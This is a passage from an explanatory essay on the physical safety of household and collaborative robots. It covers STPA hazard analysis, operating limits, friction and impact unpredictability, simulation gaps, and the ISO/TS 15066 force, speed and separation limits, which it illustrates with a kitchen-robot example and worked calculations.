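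**Unsafe control actions.** The team asks how each action could lead to a hazard. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the handbook's four ways an action can do so, which look like this for picking something up.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot does not do it | It leaves the bread knife at the edge of the table, where the child finds it |
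| The robot does it | It lifts the mug while the woman has a finger through the handle |
| It acts too early, too late or out of order | The space around the mug was clear when it looked, but the child's hand has moved in since |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | It opens the gripper before the mug is fully on the counter |

The example of the child's hand is realistic. According to *Physical AI*, a controller called π0 plans 50 small movements at a time and carries out 16 or 25 of them before it plans again, which takes 0.8 or 0.5 seconds depending on the robot's control rate. New camera images do not change the plan during that time unless something interrupts it, and a hand moving at one metre per second would travel 50 to 80 cm. A designer who did this analysis would see the need for a separate safety monitor, which can keep running throughout and interrupt the plan.

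Finally, the team identifies **loss scenarios**, which describe why each unsafe action might happen. For example, a camera cannot see into a china mug from the side, so the software may treat any mug untouched for twenty minutes as finished. The team also considers correct commands that are not carried out properly, such as when a gripper opens but stays stuck to a jammy handle. The team then turns these scenarios into requirements. The robot might have to treat every mug as full and hot until it has checked the weight and temperature. STPA is most useful when it produces rules like this one, which would cover many situations that nobody had imagined.

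Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more. In some cases, a real accident had happened that the analysts had not heard about, and only STPA found its cause. This is good evidence that STPA finds more causes than the older methods, even though Leveson developed it, but STPA could still miss some.

Most of what STPA misses will be contexts. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) applied STPA to a robot handing medicine to a patient, reasoning that the possible human actions within a given context are "finite but diverse". Roli and colleagues could accept "finite", but they would ask who supplies the context. An analyst who asks how picking up tablets could be unsafe may think of choking or of a child eating them, but never of a woman counting them. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*,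 Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that teams can check whether their set is complete. This should help them find gaps in the pattern, but it cannot help them find a category that nobody included.

Ladkin (2009) points out in *Securing the Interface* that hazard analysis at design time, by definition, covers only anticipated phenomena. Even the rules for small, orderly systems can fail to cover some situations. He describes how Bernd Sieker analysed the German rules for dispatching trains by spoken messages on quiet single-track lines, and found situations in which the rules did not explicitly give the next step.

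Ladkin's own example is a robot that pours coffee, which could pour it on someone's head if its record of where the cup is were wrong. He therefore wants everyone involved in a task, human or machine, to have compatible views of the state of the world. A pilot who realises he doesn't know what the autopilot is doing, he adds, has at least removed the contradiction between his view and the autopilot's. A robot could do something similar by marking the tablets as "purpose unknown" and asking about them, or leaving them alone. This handles a case that nobody listed. But a robot that leaves alone whatever it can't classify may also leave the bread knife, which is dangerous for the reasons given in the STPA analysis above.

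### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with cars that have no fault but whose sensors or software are not good enough for their situation. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) count it among the useful foundations for other robots as well in *Embodied AI in Action*, a report on an engineers' panel at the SAE World Congress.

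| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The robot lifts an empty mug from an empty table | The robot reaches for a mug as a child's hand moves in |
| Unknown | The woman has turned the table to face the window, and the robot copes | The woman is using the tablets to count her doses |

Engineers redesign the system so that known unsafe scenarios become safe. They also use tests, simulation and trials to find unknown unsafe scenarios, which they can then fix. The aim is to make the group of unknown unsafe scenarios small enough to accept, so the standard does not depend on a complete list, and Roli and colleagues' conclusion does not undermine it.

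The weak point in listing hazards is judging how many remain unknown. If a robot maker finds forty new hazardous scenarios in the first month of home trials and two in the sixth, the drop is encouraging, but it may only mean that few are left to find in those particular homes. A scenario found by one car is likely to be useful to others because they share the same roads, but kitchens have less in common. How often the remaining scenarios will occur is a statistical question that classifying them can't answer.

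*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the consensus view of a working group at the IEEE, the international engineers' association. The group sees two main difficulties, uncertainty and context. Uncertainty is a difficulty because engineers often check a robot against a model of its surroundings, and they cannot model what they don't know about. Context covers the social, legal and ethical circumstances that help to decide whether an action is right. Better sensors help only with uncertainty. A scale in the robot's wrist would settle whether the mug is full, but the robot could locate each tablet to the nearest millimetre and still do the wrong thing, because the right action also depends on context.

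### Restricting the environment

A maker who can't list every hazard can instead limit the conditions in which the robot operates. Li and colleagues report that the panel thought it infeasible to list every scenario, and recommended setting operating limits early. For a robot, these might cover the layout of the room, how close people may be and which objects it handles. Road engineers call such limits the operational design domain. Leahy and colleagues think the idea would be useful beyond roads but needs work, because roads are fairly structured and homes vary in different ways.

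A designer could limit the kitchen robot to clearing the table when nobody else is in the room, handling only crockery it recognises, and staying a metre from the hob. These limits would deal with the burner, the tablets and the woman leaning on the arm, but not the glass of paint thinner, because the robot would recognise the glass as crockery. The robot would also leave the bread knife on the table, where the child could find it later, because a knife is not crockery.

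The robot also has to detect when it is outside its limits. Leahy and colleagues distinguish this from the harder case in which the robot's model of its limits is wrong. For example, the robot may record the kitchen as empty because it can't see the child under the table. Monitoring software can detect that a requirement no longer holds, but it can't by itself determine how to respond. In their example, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes are weakening, and something else has to decide whether to brake earlier, keep to easier roads or stop altogether.

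Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that a robot which is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults "is not really a domestic humanoid at all". Children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home, and he thinks tighter limits would make the robot less useful.

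He is right about limits on who may live in the house. Limits on tasks and times are a much smaller loss, since a robot can still clear the table after everyone has gone to bed. The objection is much stronger for a robot that helps someone out of a chair, because that person has to be there while it works.

### When the robot changes the resident

Lee's main complaint is that the revision of ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, has no binding criterion or test for hazards that come from how a robot and a person affect each other. He accepts that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment, and that related guidance includes hazards that can arise without contact, such as unpredictability and wrong decisions by the robot.

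Within a week, the woman in the kitchen could learn that the robot takes away anything she hasn't touched for twenty minutes, and start keeping her tea in her lap and her tablets on the floor beside her chair. She could then scald herself, and the child could reach the tablets. Neither hazard existed before the robot arrived, so even the most careful survey of her kitchen beforehand would have missed them.

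Parts of the criticism go too far. The introduction to the interview says that the update does not propose testing methods for the complexities of human-robot collaboration, which could suggest that no tests exist. ISO (2020) published guidance on safety test methods for the existing edition, some for all personal care robots and others for particular types, though makers don't have to follow it. Lee also objects to the lack of enforcement mechanisms, but those are up to regulators. His narrower point about mutual influence stands. There may also be little research on which to base a test of mutual influence, since most of the studies Sárosi reviewed concentrated on physical safety, with less on standards or social questions.

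A test of this kind is possible in principle. STPA already treats people as controllers with their own mental models, so its diagram can include the woman. A maker could put robots in volunteers' homes for a few months, record which habits changed, and repeat the analysis with the new habits included. This would be slow and expensive, and somebody would have to decide what counts as failing. For example, they would have to decide whether it is a hazard or just a nuisance if the woman drinks her tea faster because of the robot.

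Lee regards such decisions as value judgements that engineers can't avoid making. A committee has to choose whose way of walking to treat as the baseline and whose idea of acceptable risk to write into the text. He says that older adults, who are often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the working groups that make these choices.

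## Why physical contact is hard to predict

Even if the kitchen robot's designers have thought of every hazard, and the robot has correctly decided to slide the mug 15 cm towards the back of the table, they can't say exactly where the mug will stop. Its path depends on things the robot's cameras can't see, such as the fine texture of the wood and how the weight sits inside the mug. The designers also can't repeat the slide exactly, because each slide changes the table top in ways nobody can fully undo. With software, an engineer can usually save a program's state, run it again on the same inputs and get the same output, even though there may be limits on what anyone can prove about the program.

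### The pushing experiments

Engineers usually model friction with Coulomb's law, in which the force resisting a slide is a fixed fraction of the force pressing the surfaces together. The simplest version assumes that this fraction, the coefficient of friction, is the same everywhere on a surface and in every direction, so identical pushes should have identical results.

Yu and colleagues at MIT collected data that test this assumption, and Ma and Rodriguez (2018) reanalysed them in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*. An industrial arm used a thin rod to push a steel block 150 mm in a straight line at 20 mm/s, starting at right angles to one of the block's edges. The arm then put the rod through a ring on the block, dragged the block back to roughly the middle of the surface and pushed again. It made 2,000 pushes on each of four materials: plywood, polyurethane and two hard plastics,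 ABS and Delrin.

The arm made the same push relative to the block every time, but the block ended up in different places. On plywood, it turned about 69° on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 5°. On some surfaces, the block's paths split into separate groups, so its end positions formed distinct clusters instead of one.

| Surface | Spread in rotation | Rotation error once the starting direction is known | Spread in distance | Distance error once the starting direction is known |
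|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 4.74° | 2.07° | 8.57 mm | 3.39 mm |
| ABS | 3.21° | 2.99° | 5.31 mm | 3.21 mm |
| Delrin | 1.28° | 1.28° | 3.21 mm | 1.61 mm |
| Polyurethane | 4.53° | 1.14° | 11.39 mm | 1.56 mm |

The distances are along the axis on which the block moved furthest. Each spread is a standard deviation, which is also the smallest typical error possible with a friction law that ignores position and direction.

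Ma and Rodriguez attribute much of the spread to the block's starting angle on the surface, which the block-centred view leaves out. The arm never dragged the block back to quite the same angle, so successive pushes crossed the surface in different directions. When they redrew the paths relative to the surface, paths that started at different angles bent in different directions and seldom crossed, which suggests a stable rule. They found that the starting angle alone predicts a good deal of what happens next.

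Friction on wood depends on the direction of sliding. The fibres run one way, so sliding along the grain differs from sliding across it. Microscopic ridges may also lean to one side, so sliding forward can differ from sliding back. In one friction model fitted to plywood, the coefficient is about 0.29 in one direction and 0.22 in the opposite direction. The friction force also need not point directly against the motion, so it can push a sliding block off course.

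The clusters came from the experimental procedure. The ring was off-centre, so each cycle of pushing and dragging turned the block slightly, until it reached an angle at which the cycle repeated itself. On ABS, the block stayed near one angle for about 150 pushes, then moved to another and stayed there. Ma and Rodriguez simulated 600 cycles on plywood from six starting angles, and with direction-dependent friction the block settled in fewer than 50 cycles each time. When they made friction equal in all directions, the simulated paths merged into a single line.

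How much the starting angle explains depends on the surface. Knowing the angle cuts the distance error by 86% on polyurethane, but it doesn't reduce the rotation error on Delrin and reduces it very little on ABS. Ma and Rodriguez think wear probably caused the remaining scatter on those two plastics, because the block was pushed in almost the same way over the same patch many times. They call the variability "explainable but inevitable in practice". Wear is a good example because the pushes themselves changed the surface that a better model would have to describe.

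### Chance and missing information

Other researchers treat friction as random. In *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping*, Zhou, Bagnell and Mason (2017) draw new friction properties from a probability distribution for each simulated push, with one setting for the amount of noise. This gives a similar-looking spread of paths. Ma and Rodriguez reply that the apparent randomness probably comes from unmeasured friction that varies with direction but is otherwise fairly fixed.

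A robot that doesn't know how a table's friction varies can predict the outcome of contact statistically, but not exactly. In the same way, a card player who can't see the top card of a shuffled pack can only give odds for it, even though the card is already fixed.

The difference matters to an engineer trying to improve predictions, because measurement can supply missing information but can't remove chance. *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017), by Maria Bauza and Alberto Rodriguez, shows that some of this information can be collected quickly. They trained a model to predict both where a pushed object would go and how much the result would vary. It beat a standard physics formula after about 100 samples and stopped improving before 1,000, which take roughly five minutes to collect. A household robot could conceivably spend that long collecting data on a new table.

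The researchers also had the arm repeat short pushes of 1 cm, 100 times each, at 11 points along the block's side and a range of angles. Any differences between repetitions were too small for the robot to sense or control. Some pushes moved the block to nearly the same place every time, while others left it in positions that spread out or fell into separate groups. The variation was between 10% and 40% of the expected movement. Its pattern stayed much the same when the researchers changed the surface, so some ways of pushing are more predictable than others on almost any surface, and a designer can program the robot to prefer them.

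How an object moves when pushed depends partly on where its weight is, which is difficult to detect by sight. For *Omnipush* (2019), Bauza, Alet and colleagues built 250 objects from interchangeable parts, some with a 60 g or 150 g weight on one side, and pushed each of them 250 times. Objects of the same shape turned differently depending on where the weight was. A robot clearing a table faces the same problem with a closed box that has a jar in one corner.

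Bauza and colleagues also pushed five objects 2,500 times each to estimate how much of the variation in outcomes no model could explain. They could give only an upper bound, since a better model or sensor might always explain more, so the data don't establish that friction is unpredictable in principle. But the data suggest that a maker who wants exact predictions would have to keep measuring every surface in the house for as long as the robot is there.

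### When two corners land at once

A rough measurement of the starting angle helps a good deal with friction, but it can help much less with collisions. Halm and Posa (2021), in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, give the example of a phone that falls upright onto flat ground, so that its two bottom corners land together. The phone is 7.4 cm wide and 16.1 cm tall. It lands at 14 cm/s, the speed it would reach by falling one millimetre. They assume that the phone and the ground are rigid, that nothing bounces and that friction is high enough to stop a corner from slipping.

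If both corners strike at exactly the same moment, the phone stops dead. If the left corner strikes first, it sticks, and the phone begins to turn about it, which drives the right corner into the ground. For a phone of width *w* and height *h* landing at speed *v*, conservation of angular momentum about the stuck corner gives the speed *u* at which the right corner hits:

*u* = 3*w*²*v* / 2(*w*² + *h*²)

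With these dimensions *u* is 3.7 cm/s. The right corner now sticks in its turn, the phone pivots on it, and the left corner lifts off at

*u*(2*h*² − *w*²) / 2(*w*² + *h*²)

or 2.7 cm/s. If the right corner strikes first, the same thing happens in mirror image.

Which corner lands first hardly matters after a fall of one millimetre, because the raised corner rises by less than a fifth of a millimetre and the phone settles. But on the same assumptions, a phone that fell more than about 11 cm would topple to the right if its left corner landed first, topple to the left if its right corner landed first, and stay standing if they landed together. A tilt of one hundredth of a degree is enough to decide the order, since it puts one corner 0.013 mm lower than the other. The outcome is deterministic, but no household robot could measure the tilt precisely enough to predict it.

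Simulation software normally picks one of these outcomes by a rule of thumb. One widely used method can only give the symmetrical result, with the phone at rest. *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts* (Halm and Posa, 2019), an earlier version of the work, warned that a robot that plans or learns with such software may rely on an outcome that a slight disturbance would change. Such collisions are common in robotics, such as when a walking robot puts down one foot while the other is still on the ground, or when an arm pushes a box along the floor into a wall.

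Halm and Posa's alternative is a set-valued model, which predicts a set of outcomes instead of one. It builds up the collision in small steps. At each step, it divides a little of the impact, in any proportion, among the corners still moving into the ground, and friction acts at each corner according to Coulomb's law. The collision ends when no corner is moving into the ground. Repeating the calculation with many different proportions gives a range of possible outcomes. For the phone, Halm and Posa ran it 16,384 times and obtained the three outcomes above, along with weaker rocking motions in between.

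They also simulated a disk landing on two others to make a small tower. The standard method predicts only that the tower stands, but theirs also predicts outcomes in which it collapses. The second prediction would be more useful for a robot that stacks dishes, even if some of the predicted collapses would never happen.

This is a form of bounded prediction. Halm and Posa proved that the calculation always finishes and that kinetic energy never increases during it, so no outcome in the set gives the phone more kinetic energy than it had on landing. However, the set is built by sampling. They proved that enough samples will cover it as closely as desired, but there is no method yet for calculating how many are enough. A safety engineer would rather have a set that is too large than one that might omit the worst outcome, and Halm and Posa leave computing a set that errs on the large side to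 future research.

### From simulation to hardware

Robot makers depend on simulators because a simulated robot can drop ten thousand mugs at little cost. But most simulators simplify contact to keep the calculations fast. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes how they simplify objects' shapes, treat flexible materials as rigid, and model varying friction poorly. Real motors also don't produce exactly the force the software commands.

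The outcome of physical contact can be hard to reproduce even in a simulator. *DexArena* (2026), a set of test tasks for robot hands, includes recordings of successful simulated attempts. When the researchers restored the starting state and replayed the same commands in the same simulator, only 3,222 of 4,112 attempts (78%) succeeded again. Replays succeeded 98% of the time for tasks that involved opening or closing something, but only 38% of the time for scooping up a tomato. Replays tended to fail more often in tasks with more contact, which fits the idea that contact magnifies tiny differences.

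Kappel, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline*, measured how closely a real robot arm's path matched a simulated one. They simulated 200 pushes of a cube, each consisting of 64 small movements, and had the arm repeat the movements without using its camera to correct them. The arm's path differed from the simulated one by 0.93 cm on average. The largest deviation in a run averaged 2.77 cm while the arm was reaching for the cube and 3.30 cm while it was pushing.

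Kappel and colleagues attribute the extra deviation mainly to the cube's mass and the table's friction, which they had not measured for the simulator. This is plausible, but contact added only about half a centimetre to a gap that was mostly there already. The figures also describe the arm's path, not the cube's, and include errors by the arm's controller. All 200 pushes still completed the task.

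The direction of a simulator's errors matters as well as their size. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) recorded real robot attempts and replayed the commands in simulation. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 765 of 897 cases, about 85%. But in the toy-packing task, the simulator more often showed a success where the real robot had failed than the reverse, so a manufacturer relying on it would overestimate how often the robot succeeds at that task.

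*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) compared several simulators with recordings of a real cube tossed onto a surface. The simulators reproduced the overall motion in a large share of the tosses, but all of them did poorly on some, often ones in which an edge or corner struck the surface. The researchers could not find any property that neatly separated these tosses from the rest. This makes certification harder, because an assessor can allow for a simulator that is always 3 cm out more easily than for one that is usually right but occasionally wrong for no identifiable reason.

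### Correcting errors along the way

In the replays, the robot continued its planned movements whatever happened. A robot with feedback measures the result as it goes and adjusts, so it needs only a rough idea of which way the next nudge will move the object, rather than an accurate prediction of the whole push.

In *Push Anything*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a system that tracks objects with a camera and revises its plan several times a second. The system used the same mass and inertia for every object, although the objects ranged from an egg carton to a heavy clamp. It still brought single objects to within 2 cm and 5.7° of a target in 700 of 701 trials. It therefore achieved a highly predictable end result by an unpredictable route. With two objects on the table, it took between 42 seconds and nearly four minutes to reach the target.

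With four objects, the success rate fell to 50 out of 63. Every failure in the study, including the single one in the 701, happened because an object had moved beyond the robot's reach. Feedback helps only while the robot can still correct the error. If a mug drifts 3 cm to the left, the robot can push it back, but if the mug falls off the table, even a perfectly accurate camera won't help the robot recover it.

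A robot that keeps correcting its errors can also create a hazard. Suppose a robot is pushing a rack of test tubes along a hospital bench and a nurse holds the rack back. The controller detects that the rack is behind schedule and pushes harder, and nothing in a simple controller stops the force from building up. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (Cufino, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes the arm compliant, so that it gives like a spring when someone pushes against it. The controller can still build up force by moving the point that the spring pulls towards, so the method also sets an energy budget. The software tracks the energy going into the push and changes the commanded speed when the arm is about to exceed the budget. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on two real robots. Capping the energy doesn't establish how much force a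 person can safely take, so force needs separate limits.

Some mechanisms reduce errors without sensing. Zhou and colleagues note that Matthew Mason studied pushing as a mechanical funnel, in which many different starting positions lead to nearly the same final one. For example, pushing a book against a wall straightens it, even if no one knows how crooked it was. They also mention a compliant device that makes a robot much more likely to get a peg into a hole when its aim is slightly off. In both cases contact makes the result more predictable, rather than less predictable as with the phone.

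How much feedback helps depends on the controller using it. Kappel and colleagues trained a controller on their 200 real pushes and gave it camera images of the cube. It succeeded in only 6 of 20 trials, although replaying the recorded movements without camera feedback had worked every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the replays began with the cube close to its planned position, while the controller had to locate it. They suspect that the controller had too few training examples and that changes in lighting impaired its performance. *Physical AI* adds that feedback can amplify any mismatch between training and reality, since an early mistake can put the robot in a situation absent from its training, where its next action is likely to be worse.

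For the mug, a designer could combine several of these methods. The robot could use one of the steadier ways of pushing, check the mug's position every few centimetres, and keep it further from the edge than the largest error seen in tests. The designer could also fit a raised rim to the counter, which would keep a slowly sliding mug from falling off, whichever way it drifted, although a tall, full mug might tip over when it hit the rim.

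## How limits on force, speed and distance bound the harm

Standards for industrial robots limit how hard a robot may press, how fast it may move or how close it may come to people. These limits apply whichever movement the robot makes, so they protect people without anyone having to predict its path.

Most of the limits on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the four ways of working it allows. The robot can stand still while a person is near, or a person can guide it by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot stays away from people. In power and force limiting, it may touch them, but only gently. An annex of ISO 10218-2:2025 includes the same limits for gentle contact, unchanged,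 according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

### A speed limit for contact

Power and force limiting starts from the largest force a body part may take and works back to a speed. The model is simple. The robot is a block of mass *m*ᴿ moving at speed *v*, the body part is a block of mass *m*ᴴ at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness *k*. When the robot hits the spring, it slows down and the body part speeds up. The spring presses hardest at the moment when both blocks move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is

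*u* = *m*ᴿ*v* / (*m*ᴿ + *m*ᴴ)

At that moment the two blocks have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it. The difference is

½*m*ᴿ*v*² − ½(*m*ᴿ + *m*ᴴ)*u*² = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*ᴿ*m*ᴴ / (*m*ᴿ + *m*ᴴ)

Engineers call *μ* the reduced mass. The missing energy is in the spring, and a spring pressing with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the fastest the robot may be going when it touches someone:

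*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

ISO/TS 15066 derives this by assuming that the robot and the person don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force has peaked by the time any bounce begins.

For the robot's mass, the specification takes half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole of the load. An arm with 24 kg of moving parts that is carrying 3 kg therefore counts as 15 kg. For people it has a table of forces, stiffnesses and masses, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce. It allows twice the listed force during the first half second of contact, except on the head, because tissue tolerates a short blow better than a long squeeze. For the 15 kg robot, the formula gives these speeds:

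| Body part | Force limit, squeeze / blow | Stiffness | Effective mass | Top speed if the part can move away | Top speed if it is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 / 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Chest | 140 / 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 / 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.67 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Face | 65 / 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

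A robot is allowed to hit a person's hand more than twice as fast as their chest, even though both have the same force limit and the hand is stiffer. A free hand is light enough to move out of the way before the force builds up, whereas the chest has much of the body's mass behind it.

A hand lying on a work surface under a descending gripper can't move out of the way. For such cases, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the trapped part as if it had infinite mass, so that *μ* becomes the robot's full 15 kg. The last column of the table uses this correction. ISO/TS 15066 drops the doubling of the force but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kg, which would allow 0.67 m/s, about five times as fast as the correction does. This looks like an error in the method, and it matters most for hands because they often rest on work surfaces.

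The specification is also unclear about which contacts count as short. Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, found that the specification defines a transient contact in one place by whether the body part can recoil, and in another by how long the force lasts. An assessor could therefore cite the text to justify applying either the higher or the lower limit to the first blow to a trapped hand.

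*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a simpler rule, the reduced-speed mode in the final draft of ISO 10218-2, under which any contact counts as safe while the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg, that speed is nearly twice what the formula allows for a face or a trapped hand. The rule is easier to check than the formula, but it can't be right for every robot, because its speed limit is the same however heavy the robot is.

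### Where the force limits come from

ISO/TS 15066 aims to keep any accidental contact below the point where it starts to hurt. To find that point, a team at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), this work supplied the pressure limits for fairly narrow objects that clamp the body. The limits for blunt objects, including the forces in the table, came from a survey of older literature, and Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary.

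They ran their own tests to replace them, with 112 volunteers and 28 places on the body. To imitate pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a metal block or a foam pad into the volunteer at one millimetre per second, and the volunteer released it with a switch at the first slight pain. To imitate a collision, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same place a little faster each time until the volunteer said it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles just before the blow.

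Doubling the limit for short blows was about right on average, since the limits for blunt impacts were 1.8 times those for pinching. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body, so doubling is too generous in some places. The force limits differed more from the standard's. For a blow to the breastbone, Behrens and colleagues propose 110 N where the standard allows 280 N, which would cut the speed at which the 15 kg robot could touch a chest from 0.54 m/s to 0.21 m/s. For the back of the hand, their 250 N is close to the standard's 280 N.

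Behrens and colleagues propose limits at the 75th percentile of their volunteers' pain thresholds, the same percentile that ISO/TS 15066 uses for its pressure limits. About three people in four would therefore feel slight pain at the limit. But Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force at which pain begins, so a healthy adult still has a fair margin before injury.

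The limits may not hold for people unlike the volunteers, who were all between 16 and 67. Doctors excluded anyone whose medical conditions might have caused complications. The woman of 80 in the kitchen and her three-year-old great-grandson are both outside that age range. Doctors also ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage nerves that control essential functions, so the researchers estimated its limit from the temple. No one tested eyes. Most tests on the head had about 20 volunteers, while most tests on the arms and legs had about 40.

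Further studies have filled few of these gaps. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men, and *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which had 37 volunteers, found that its results and those of earlier studies varied considerably because each team had used different contact conditions.

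Researchers can't deliberately injure volunteers, so they rely on other injury data, which Zanella and colleagues trace to car-crash research, including tests on dead bodies and crash dummies and reconstructions of accidents. These sources can show how much energy breaks a skull, but they provide little information about where mild injury begins in a living person.

Even good force limits for children wouldn't be enough, because children are also shorter. An arm that passes just above a kitchen table is level with a standing adult's abdomen, where the formula allows 0.67 m/s, but roughly level with a three-year-old's face, where even the adult limit is only 0.13 m/s.

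Sharp objects need a different kind of limit because pain and injury depend on pressure, the force divided by the area it acts on. A force of 140 N produces a pressure of 70 N/cm² when spread over 2 cm², but 14,000 N/cm² on a knife edge touching 0.01 cm². ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the robot's own surface, but a robot that clears tables will sometimes carry a knife. No useful force limit makes that safe, so the designer has to cover the blade, point it away from people or keep the robot at a distance.

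### Keeping a distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot must stop before anyone can reach it. The distance it must keep is the sum of several smaller distances. Suppose an arm is moving towards someone at 1 m/s, its sensors and computer take 0.1 seconds to react, and it then takes 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop at a steady rate. Standards usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. The other values are plausible for a good sensor.

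| Part of the distance | How it arises | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 m/s for 0.4 seconds | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 1 m/s for 0.1 seconds | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | From 1 m/s to rest in 0.3 seconds | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Error in the person's position | Sensor accuracy | 0.10 m |
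| Error in the robot's position | Joint and mounting accuracy | 0.02 m |
| **Total** | | **1.21 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance. A slower robot still needs less room, mainly because the person has less time to walk before it stops. At 0.25 m/s with the same braking, the total drops to 0.63 m.

The robot doesn't have to predict where anybody is going, but the method assumes a top speed for people. If the great-grandson runs at 3 m/s, he covers 1.20 m in the same 0.4 seconds and the total rises to 1.77 m. A robot that keeps 1.21 m away would still be moving when he reached it. The method also fails if the sensors can't detect him. The designer needs to use the longest possible stopping distance, not a typical one, and engineers can sometimes prove that maximum formally.

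A clear space of 1.2 m is reasonable in a warehouse, but in most kitchens the robot would have to stop whenever somebody came in. *A General Safety Framework* describes switching between the two methods according to distance, so that the arm moves quickly while nobody is near and slows to the contact limit when someone comes close. This suits a household robot much better than either method alone, because it would usually be clearing a table with nobody beside it.

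Neither method can limit what the person does. The contact formula uses the robot's speed relative to the person, so someone who walks into the arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds the chest limit by a factor of three even if the arm is still. A designer can round the corners and pad the edges, but because people also walk into ordinary objects such as doors, a certificate can reasonably cover only the danger the robot adds.

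### What changed in 2025

Something in the robot must enforce each limit, usually a safety function with a required performance level. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) reports that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 part 1 required "just a few" safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. Roberta Nelson Shea led the working group behind the new edition of the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. She thinks every manufacturer has gaps to close and expects the old edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

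Much of the change makes explicit what careful readers had already inferred. For arms mounted on a track or other moving base, manufacturers must now explain how to make the speed limit cover the combined motion of arm and base. If an arm swings at 0.5 m/s on a base moving at 0.5 m/s, its gripper can pass a person at 1 m/s without triggering the arm's own speed limit. The edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, which makes sense because an intruder who could change a speed limit could remove the protection without touching the robot.

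Part 1 of ISO 10218 divides robots into Class I, broadly for small robots that can't move fast or push hard, and Class II, for all the others. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) notes that the classes come with their own test methods. Separating the classes makes sense because an electronic failure matters less in a robot too weak to hurt anyone, so its electronics don't need to be as reliable.

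Part 2 no longer treats a robot as collaborative in itself, only an application. Makers had sold some arms as "cobots", and Zanella and colleagues warn that buyers could take this to mean the arms were safe whatever they did. Nelson Shea explains that an application includes the gripper, the object it holds and the program. An arm that passes when holding a sponge could therefore fail when holding a bread knife.

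### Safety in the body itself

A designer can also make the limits easier to meet by changing the robot's body. This is the best argument that having a body can make a robot safer instead of less predictable. ISO 12100 also puts this kind of measure first.

Mass has the clearest effect. If the robot's effective mass drops from 15 kg to 3 kg, the formula's speed limit for contact with a chest rises from 0.54 to 1.06 m/s. For a trapped hand, the limit rises from 0.13 to 0.30 m/s. For a free hand, it hardly changes, because almost any robot is heavy compared with a hand.

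Padding makes the contact softer. Suppose the designer covers the arm with foam that has a stiffness of 25 N/mm. The foam and the hand act as two springs in a row, with a combined stiffness of 18.75 N/mm, a quarter of the hand's own. The speed limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so it doubles. The foam has to be thick enough to compress by about 11 mm at 280 N, or the person hits the hard shell underneath. Padding can also spread the force over a larger area, which reduces the pressure.

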